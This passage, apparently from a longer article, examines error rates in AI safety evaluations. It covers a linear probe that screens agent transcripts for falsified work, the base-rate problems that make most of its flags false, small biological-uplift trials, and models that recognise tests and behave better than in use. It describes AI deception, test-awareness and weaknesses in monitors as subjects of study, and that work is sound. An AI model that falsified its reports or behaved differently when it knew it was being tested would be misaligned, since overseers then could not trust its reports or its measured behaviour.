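Researchers are also building detectors for deception by AI models, and these have the same error rates as text detectors. One kind, a linear probe, computes a score from the numbers inside a neural network as it processes text. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested such a probe on transcripts of AI agents working under pressure. A separate open model read the transcripts of Google's Gemini, and the probe scored the open model's internal activity for signs that Gemini had falsified something.

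The probe's AUC was 0.979, so a falsified transcript almost always scored higher than an honest one. But when the researchers set the threshold to flag 2% of neutral turns (single steps in a transcript where nothing was wrong), the probe caught only 56.8% of the falsified transcripts, and when they set it to flag 1%, the probe caught 18.9%.

Suppose a company uses the probe to screen a million transcripts, 100 of which contain falsification, and assume for simplicity that the false positive rate applies to whole transcripts. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flags about 57 falsified transcripts and 20,000 honest ones, so about one flag in 350 is correct. At 1%, it flags about 19 falsified transcripts and 10,000 honest ones, so about one in 530 is correct. The stricter setting makes each flag less likely to be correct because it halves the false flags but loses two thirds of the real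 ones.

That is unusual, because a stricter threshold normally makes flags more reliable. This could be because a few neutral turns got extremely high scores, as some human passages did from GPTZero, or because the test had too few neutral turns to place a 1% threshold precisely. With 500 neutral turns, for example, a threshold meant to flag 1% of them could flag anywhere from 0.3% to 2%, even if all the turns were independent.

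Measuring false positives per turn also makes the detector look better than it would in use. If turns were independent, a 2% false positive rate per turn would produce at least one false flag in 64% of honest 50-turn transcripts, and a 1% rate would do so in 39%. Turns in the same transcript probably resemble one another, which would lower those figures, but a company needs the rate for whole transcripts.

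### When a small test is still worth running

Evaluators can reply that a costly small test is better than none when a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic describes AI-assisted biological attacks as unlikely but potentially very severe. When it released Claude Opus 4, it added stronger safeguards without proof that they were needed, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

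The value of a small test for that decision depends on its result. In the imagined trial with four people in each group, suppose that a dangerous model raises the success rate from 25% to 75%, a safe one leaves it at 25%, and evaluators initially put the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%. If everyone with AI succeeds and everyone without it fails, that chance rises to about 81%. Any other result, treated simply as "not significant", lowers it only to 4.5%. A trial this small can therefore provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but hardly ever that it is safe.

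The starting assumption therefore matters as much as the sample. A trial with eight people will clear nearly every model if the company assumes a model is safe until shown to be dangerous, and none if it assumes a model is dangerous until shown to be safe. The first assumption also gives the company a reason to keep its trials small. A university must also choose what to assume about a flagged student, but there the presumption of innocence protects a person.

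Evaluators also rarely rely on one test. METR (2026) judged in September that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. It based that judgment mainly on one task, training a small language model efficiently, and on information from Anthropic. Success on one task proves that a model can do it, but is little evidence of how often the model would succeed at other work. For its broader view, METR refers readers to its later assessment, which used far more internal information.

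Safety evaluations differ from tests of text detectors because the behavior they measure can change. An essay from 2021 stays the same when a detector checks it, but an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. More trials of the same kind would then only measure its test behavior more precisely. Users also change what they do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because people will get better at using AI and newer tools will do more of the work.

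Models also improve so quickly that a large trial can be out of date when it is published. The 153 novices used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The research group's own account, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports 156 hours of work over the eight weeks. A trial with 400 people in each group would need about five times as many participants, and probably more time or more laboratories. If it took an extra year, it would give a precise answer about models that few people still used, and a smaller trial of current models might come closer to the truth.
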